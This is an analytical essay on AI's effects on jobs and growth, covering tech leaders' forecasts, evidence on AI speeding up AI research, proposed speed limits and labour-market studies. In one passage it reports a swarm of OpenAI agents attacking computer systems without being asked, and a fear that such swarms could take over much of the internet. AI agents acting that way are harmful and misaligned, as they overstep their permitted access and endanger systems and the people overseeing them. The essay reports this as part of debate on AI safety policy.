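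On this account, people lost their jobs because AI spending competed with payroll for money, even if nobody believed AI could do their work. But the savings were small compared with the spending. Meta planned to spend $115–135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026). If each employee costs Meta $400,000 a year, cutting 8,000 people and 6,000 planned roles saves $5.6 billion a year, or 4–5% of the planned spending.

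Reuters later reported another motive. According to Tangermann's summary of its investigation, Meta developed a plan under Zuckerberg, called Project Organization Transformation, for AI agents to take over the roles of thousands of employees. Executives at first wanted to cut teams by as much as 60%, but that soon proved unrealistic, and Meta called off a second wave of layoffs. The Next Web reported that the company was also recording employees' keystrokes to train AI agents.

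If Reuters is right, Zuckerberg was preparing to automate his own employees' work at about the time he was telling Complex that companies should put people's productivity first. His forecast could still be right, because it covers the whole economy and allows for big companies to shrink. But the plan suggests that an employer who sincerely prefers to empower workers may still automate their work when that looks cheaper. The plan's failure lends some support to Huang's view that AI can't yet replace people on this scale. However, Huang accuses executives of blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes, whereas Meta publicly gave ordinary financial reasons while privately planning to replace people with AI.

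### Opposition to a slowdown

In September 2026, both men rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had just proposed one, with outside evaluators working inside the labs and cooperation between governments, and Altman and Hassabis broadly supported the idea. Huang said each company should pace itself until it was confident the market would appreciate its product. "We don't need any new laws," he said, as quoted in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). He also called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (CBS News, 2026).

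Huang had sounded friendlier to regulation in May. When Quick asked whether the government had a role, he answered "Oh, absolutely", and said regulators should treat AI in medical scanners like any other medical instrument. He was surprised that self-driving cars didn't have to pass a driving test. He may want rules for particular uses of AI, including new ones such as a driving test for cars, but none for the pace of development.

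Zuckerberg argued in September that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train models safely, because it faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. In the August essay he had warned that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign rivals. He proposed instead that labs show the government their unfinished models during training, and said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for each release.

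The slowdown proposals were mainly about keeping AI under control, but they would also give workers more time. The incentives Huang and Zuckerberg rely on don't protect those workers. Customers may reject a dangerous product, and courts may make a company pay for harm, but when an employer replaces a bookkeeper with a safe, reliable AI system, the bookkeeper isn't the customer and usually has nobody to sue. A slowdown wouldn't necessarily help people win the race Zuckerberg describes, however, since it would delay the AI tutors meant to retrain them as well as the systems that replace them.

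## Whether AI will speed up its own development

How long workers and governments have to adapt to AI depends largely on whether it takes over AI research. Earlier technologies never took over their own development. Steam engines helped their industry grow by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but engineers still had to invent the next engine. If AI can invent its own successors, and each is better at research than the last, society could have less time to adapt than it had with any past technology.

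This is the first point on which the leaders really disagree. Amodei thinks AI may soon build its successors unaided, while Suleyman thinks runaway self-improvement is decades away. Different definitions of AGI explain much of the gap between the leaders' predicted dates for it, but they don't explain this disagreement.

### Compounding and bottlenecks

Suppose a lab needs six months to develop a new generation of AI, and each generation speeds up research enough that the next takes 20% less time. The second generation takes 4.8 months, the third 3.8 and the tenth less than one. Even an infinite number of generations would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total. That result isn't realistic, but it shows why people talk about an intelligence explosion.

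Now suppose that two of the six months go to work that smarter researchers can't speed up, such as the main training run or experiments that need scarce chips. Only the other four months shrink by 20% with each generation. A generation then always takes more than two months, so development never reaches three times its original speed.

| | No speed-up | Compounding | Compounding with a two-month bottleneck |
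|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth generation takes | 6 months | 24 days | 2.5 months |
| Twentieth generation takes | 6 months | Under 3 days | 2.1 months |
| Ten generations take | 5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Twenty generations take | 10 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |

The bottleneck matters most in the later generations. The last ten take less than three months in total with pure compounding, which is shorter than many retraining courses. The bottleneck stretches that to almost two years, long enough for a bookkeeper to learn another trade or a parliament to pass a law. But the two versions are only about five weeks apart after three generations, which take little more than a year, so the first year of data from the labs may not show which one is right.

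Both versions leave things out. Research may get harder as the easy ideas run out. If each generation takes 25% more work than the last, and AI makes researchers another 25% faster each time, the effects cancel out and a new generation keeps arriving every six months. On the other hand, AI might shrink the bottleneck by finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power.

### Where each leader stands

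Amodei expects self-improvement soonest. At Davos in January, he hoped only that AI would soon speed up the development of its successors. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models make the arithmetic on a lab's chips more efficient and write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon. His co-founder Jack Clark told Axios in May that there was a better than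 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

In 2025, Altman already imagined compressing a decade of research into a month. His recent worry about labs starting full self-improvement suggests he no longer thinks of it as remote.

Hassabis is less certain. He has doubts about natural science, where somebody may have to run experiments, so his view is closer to the bottleneck model, at least outside computing.

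Zuckerberg also takes AI self-improvement seriously. He says he has seen glimpses of it at Meta, but he hasn't said how fast he expects it to go. He is optimistic about jobs even though he thinks AI can improve itself. Suleyman, by contrast, expects the singularity to take a long time, which fits his view that structural unemployment is a problem for 2050.

Huang has not clearly predicted whether AI will speed up its own development. He has described AI enormously speeding up the exploration of ideas, which is one part of research, but he didn't say whether the other parts would keep up or what would happen if AI also chose which ideas to explore.

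### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed case that AI is speeding up AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They admit that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without considering their quality.

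Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. The company regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 its best model averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But this test doesn't show how well the models choose what to research, because they are given the goal and judged on how fast the code runs.

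In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a properly trained strong model each team could close. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

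Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. An AI judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so this doesn't show that AI now has better judgement than they do. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

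Favaro and Clark answer that AI may not need brilliant judgement. They argue that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already good at this. They think the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the research while people still choose its direction. They also expect bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the steps that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole process.

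Amdahl's law explains why eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as much progress. If coding took half the time needed to develop a model and became eight times faster, while everything else stayed the same, development would take 56% as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the speed of development.

An outside estimate comes to about the same figure. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic would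 have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The doubling is very uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other labs. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

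METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. But a lab's speed would double in both versions of the simple model, even the one in which it never triples, and people may not notice a bottleneck until everything around it has sped up.

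### Does the rest of the industry show the same thing?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

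A few weeks later the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, though they seem to conflict. If research is getting harder, even a large contribution from AI may only keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term loosely, to mean any help AI gives in building its successors, or he may have been describing gains that came after the October report.

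Google's finding is good evidence that automating coding doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Anthropic could still be right about itself, since the two labs may organise their research differently and be at different stages.

Industry-wide measures show some acceleration. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If the two scores are on the same scale, the best score rose 20 points in a year, about 1.4 times the earlier trend. METR found the same multiple when it included other labs, though it compared different periods.

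AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI could do very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People had found a better way to train AI, and another such discovery could produce a jump in 2026 with or without self-improvement.

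OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

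Most of the improvement came recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, reports that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to emerge at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. The score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. Pachocki thought another rapid series of advances in this kind of training was conceivable as soon as 2027.

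Sevenfold is a misleading measure of how much faster AI is improving, because perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite coming out almost three years apart. Models got far better at reasoning in those years, mostly through later stages of training, so the old rate leaves out much of AI's progress. The researcher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI admits that it tested its models on only a small amount of text.

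The curve shows that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but not whether people or AI made the discoveries responsible. METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because METR examined how the work was done, though outsiders can't see most of its findings. AI is probably speeding up research at one leading lab by somewhat less than a factor of two. That is enough that self-improvement can't be dismissed as science fiction, but far less than the speedup needed to do a decade's research in a month.

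### Calls for a speed limit

Proposals to slow AI down are also evidence of when their supporters expect AI to start improving itself, because limiting self-improvement now would be pointless if it were decades away.

Amodei's September essay shows that he thinks there is little time. In 2023, he considered a pause pointless, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. In the essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

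He proposed three steps, which he called "pacing the frontier". First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI progresses. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not want to stop development, and expected progress to "still seem fast".

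In Part 2 he turned this into an outline for legislation, with required risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic would adopt a 14-day version immediately. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic was also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

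The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Dario Amodei's offer to wait 14 days per generation of Claude almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. The waits would then add up to 84 days, and he considers even this optimistic. He objects above all that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

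Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and an experiment, which he hopes to formalise later. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark give Anthropic's reason for not going much further alone. They argue that one lab could pause immediately but would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would mainly change which company is in front. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one lab, but it doesn't explain why the wait should be 14 days rather than 30.

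Häggström's arithmetic also assumes that research stops during each wait, which is generous to Anthropic because its staff can go on using the previous model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tried to allow for this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much each measure would delay two milestones:

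| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland still called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising. He expected that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

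A fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. In the compounding example, a 14-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by less than 8% but makes a three-day generation more than five times as long. If research actually stopped during each wait, the last ten of the twenty generations would take about seven and a half months instead of less than three. With a 90-day wait, they would take more than two and a half years. Because the rule would restore a bottleneck after AI had removed the natural ones, the idea is more useful than Häggström allows, though he is right that the current version gains very little time.

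Hassabis also raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown in his July plan for a standards body. He wants the option available if testing shows it is needed, whereas Amodei wants to start slowing down now. This difference fits their forecasts, since Hassabis is less sure that AI will be able to improve itself without human help in every field.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even perfectly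 aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

This forecast is more cautious than the one in Altman's 2025 essay, because it assumes that AI could outpace people even if the technical work on alignment succeeds. It still sets only a very loose limit. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called its two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

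Pachocki's perplexity scores could eventually provide the missing numbers. He proposed that labs agree on common thresholds and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's curve in return. But Kaplan (2026) warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is incomplete as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could stay below an agreed threshold and still make its models much better at AI research.

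## How quickly new abilities change the economy and jobs

Better AI affects the world outside the labs only when people use it. Altman now thinks slow adoption has kept the transition calm, while Amodei expects start-ups to speed up adoption by taking customers from firms that hesitate to use AI. Huang and Amodei also disagree about whether firms will need fewer people once they automate work.

### Why steam and electricity took decades

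James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850. Early engines burned so much coal that water wheels were cheaper for many mills. Steam brought widespread economic gains only after engineers had developed high-pressure engines and others had built railways and steamships around them.

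Electricity was also slow to change factories. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The large rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s, as the economist Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. This change saved some fuel, but the large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shaft. The new arrangement usually required a new building, and few owners would tear down a working factory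 to get one.

Individual firms often go through a small version of this. Manufacturers' productivity tends to follow a J-shape after they adopt a new technology, according to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, an article by a Federal Reserve official. Productivity falls at first, while the firm pays for the adjustment, and later rises above its old level.

Firms bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the economic returns didn't become visible until the late 1990s, after firms had also paid for software, retraining and reorganisation. This history comes from *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

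### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread much as electricity did. They count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. In their view, inventing a more capable model is only the first stage. Developers then have to build reliable products with it, people have to learn when to use them, and firms, professions and laws have to adapt. They argue that inventing better models faster does little to speed up that adaptation.

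Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, partly because organisations adopt new methods cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. Many of the prediction tools in such fields still use statistical techniques that are decades old. Developers also learn some things only when a technology is in use. Self-driving cars, for example, had to be improved gradually on real roads, because no laboratory contains everything a driver might meet. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into test scores, since a lawyer's daily work is different from answering bar exam questions. They expect much of people's future work to consist of directing and checking AI, which is close to Huang's view.

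AI has some advantages that electricity lacked. Firms already own the computers, so they don't have to rewire a building. AI agents can also help with the installation, for example by connecting two old databases or writing a training course. And an AI system that uses a screen and keyboard as a person does, like the "powerful AI" Amodei describes, might take over a desk job without any change to the office. According to SIEPR, people who expect rapid change also point to how quickly AI has spread and how many occupations it affects at once.

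How quickly AI changes the economy and jobs probably depends most on its ability to use a screen and keyboard. If firms have to reorganise before they benefit from AI, as they did with electricity, the inertia Altman describes could last for many years. But the main cause of electricity's delay disappears if AI can do existing jobs as they stand. Legal responsibility and customers' trust would still slow adoption in medicine and law, but they would do little to protect telephone sales jobs.

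### How far AI has spread

Estimates of how many US firms use AI vary widely. Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, put the share at 78%. The Census Bureau found 18% around the turn of the year, but its headline figure counts all firms equally, and larger firms use AI more. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the Census figure to 32%.

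Even the high estimate is a poor measure of how much firms use AI. The executives in the Atlanta survey had seen little effect on productivity or employment. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms made only shallow use of AI and had mainly bought subscriptions. Giving staff a chatbot without changing anything else seems similar to attaching an electric motor to a factory's old drive shaft.

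Cost can also slow adoption. Uber's chief operating officer said AI spending was getting "harder to justify" after the company's technology chief had used up his 2026 budget, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*.

Shallow use helps explain why large gains in experiments haven't raised productivity much across the economy. SIEPR cites one study in which programmers finished tasks 56% faster with an AI coding tool, and another in which an AI assistant raised productivity at a call centre by 15%, and by 30% among novices. If workers across the economy used AI for a tenth of their hours and did that part of their work 50% faster, they would save a third of that tenth, or about 3% of their time. Spread over four years, the gain would be less than 1% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changes productivity.

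### What AI has added to GDP

AI has produced a large investment boom, but it has added little to US GDP. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on the buildings and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which is 1.3% of GDP more than the earlier trend would have produced. But Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, mostly computers, and imports don't count towards GDP. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP.

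Furman tested this with the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, which also allows for effects such as higher interest rates. When he added the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, the total effect on GDP rose to 0.6%. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) had already found that AI investment in 2025 contributed less to growth than the spending suggested, once they subtracted imported hardware.

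These estimates cover the building and financing of AI, and would be much the same if nobody used the data centres. The growth that Hassabis and Amodei predict has to come from what AI does once it is running, and Furman calls the signs of such growth so far "debatable and not large".

US output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a Federal Reserve measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder rose by only 0.07% over the same period, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say they think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it, though they expect AI to have large effects eventually.

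Even the most conservative reading of Hassabis's formula implies growth of 7% a year, and Amodei has suggested 10–20%. Economic data don't yet show growth close to either rate. Both men expect such growth only after much more capable AI arrives, so its absence doesn't prove them wrong, but their forecasts still rest on expectations about the technology rather than on economic data.

### Science: faster ideas, slower tests

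Hassabis and Amodei both expect some of the largest gains to come through science, where AI has spread unusually fast. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed US and British scientists, who numbered 637 according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

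A scientist who works 45 hours a week and saves seven of them could do about 18% more in the same time, and only if nothing else delayed the work. That is a large gain for one person but far less than the tenfold acceleration that Amodei predicts for biology.

Nearly half of the scientists surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble. AI made it easier to analyse data and write code, so physical experiments and checking results became the bottleneck. Codreanu and his colleagues also found that scientists spent substantial time verifying AI output. The survey depends on scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI, but a growing backlog isn't an especially flattering result for the company.

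OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar imbalance in what scientists ask ChatGPT to do. In *Science at the Frontier*, they analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Even if a laboratory did this work twice as fast, it might still have to wait for slow experiments, such as those that require mice to age for six months.

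This supports Hassabis's caution about the natural sciences. It also fits Amodei's account of physical limits, although his forecast for biology requires AI to get around most of those limits, for example by designing better experiments or running robotic laboratories. So far, scientists have reported that the bottleneck has moved, but not that anyone has removed it.

### When automation creates jobs

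In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power had so many new uses. Huang expects the same to happen to labour. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. When the price falls, customers spend more in total if the elasticity is above 1, the same if it is 1, and less if it is below 1.

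Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in a job, so that each worker produces ten times as much. Some firms already describe gains on that scale. Herrera (2026) reported in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* that the founder of the logistics start-up Auger says his 80 engineers now work at the speed of 800. Suppose also that the AI costs almost nothing, wages stay the same, and competition cuts the product's price to a tenth of what it was.

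Sales then grow by a factor of 10 to the power of the elasticity. Each worker produces ten times as much, so dividing by ten gives the number of workers that firms need. Employment therefore changes by a factor of 10 to the power of (elasticity − 1):

- With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow 3.2-fold and employment falls to 0.32 of its old level.
- With an elasticity of 1, sales grow tenfold and employment stays the same.
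- With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow almost 32-fold and employment rises to 3.2 times its old level.

The same technology could destroy two-thirds of the jobs in one occupation and triple them in another, depending on how elastic demand is. Demand for food has low elasticity. People don't eat twice as much when food costs half as much, so farm employment could fall a long way even if farmers still did part of the work themselves.

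Huang's forecast also depends on prices falling. If employers and AI companies kept some of the gain, so that the price fell only to a fifth of its old level, employment would be 0.22, 0.5 and 1.1 times what it was before in the three cases. Even very responsive demand would then barely increase the number of jobs.

The table shows employment, as a multiple of its old level, when AI takes over the last 10%. The final column assumes that demand has an elasticity of 1.5 and that each unit of output also needs AI costing 1% of the old price, which keeps the price from falling to zero.

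| Share of the work that AI does | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 1.5, with AI at 1% of the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 1 | 32 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When AI does 100% of the work, firms need no workers, however much they sell. In the final column, which is the most realistic and the most troubling, employment more than triples as AI's share of the work rises to 99%, and then collapses. Somebody who studied the occupation at 90% would find excellent evidence for Huang's forecast, but that evidence wouldn't show what happens at 100%, which is the case Amodei worries about. That case may never matter if AI never gets reliably past 95%.

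These calculations each cover a single occupation. When a service gets cheaper and its customers don't buy much more of it, they have money left over to spend on something else. That spending employs other people, which is the main reason two centuries of machines haven't caused permanent mass unemployment. Spending would stop creating jobs this way only if AI could do most of the other work too. Huang and Amodei therefore disagree about whether the bottom row will be true of nearly every job at once.

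So far, employment trends in programming, the occupation AI has changed most, are closer to Huang's prediction. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed rose by more than 18% in the year to May 2026, while total openings fell by 4.3%, Axios reported. Employment in coding-heavy occupations has continued to grow, though more slowly than before, according to SIEPR.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

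Young workers have done much worse than the overall figures suggest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three-fifths grew by about 10%. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, these workers would now hold 110 jobs there for every 100 in 2022. They hold 89, which is 19% fewer. News reports mention this 19% gap, but it includes growth that didn't happen as well as an actual fall in employment, which accounts for more than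 half of it. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The losses occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment held steady or grew in those where people use it more as an aid.

The pattern fits Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, but the change is smaller and slower than he predicted. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. If it keeps widening by four points every eleven months, it will reach 50% in about 2033, several years after his original deadline. He expects the losses to accelerate as AI improves, so assuming a constant rate may not be a fair test of his forecast. The group is also only a rough stand-in for entry-level office workers, since it includes call-centre staff.

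Altman's remark in May that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he expected may still be right, depending on what he expected. But job losses among young workers can be hard to see in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the loss would be little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample. Amodei's forecast implies a loss of about 5% of all jobs, on the rough assumptions used earlier.

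AI may not have caused all of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stayed at about 18 percentage points. But adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halved the difference to about 9 points, and the margin of error included zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect.

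The timing also casts doubt on whether AI caused the decline, because hiring in the exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when AI could do very little. SIEPR notes that with further adjustments the decline among beginners becomes noticeable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say in their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they can't yet answer the question definitively. They also found a larger gap in the payroll data than in national surveys.

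Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, which is close to the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Canadian youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak market for all young workers explains at least part of the decline.

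None of this fits Huang's forecast well. His best reply is that firms need time to redesign junior jobs around AI, and that the growth where AI serves as an aid is an early sign of this redesign.

### The firms that spend most on AI

Huang can cite a study by Kharazian and his colleagues that found nearly the opposite. They matched firms' payments to AI companies with staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The payment data came from Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment. Their sample contained 21,559 US firms, and they counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

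The top third of adopters by spending per employee, which spent about $34 a month on average, had roughly 10% more staff and 12% more entry-level staff over the next two years than the comparison firms. The other adopters, which spent about $3 per employee, showed no significant change.

But heavy adopters were unusual before they bought any AI. They averaged 27 employees, compared with 193 at light adopters. The typical heavy adopter had grown by 8.9% in the previous year, while the typical firm that never adopted had grown by 1.6%. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of other firms. A start-up that has just raised money may well hire ten people and buy an AI coding tool in the same month, without either causing the other.

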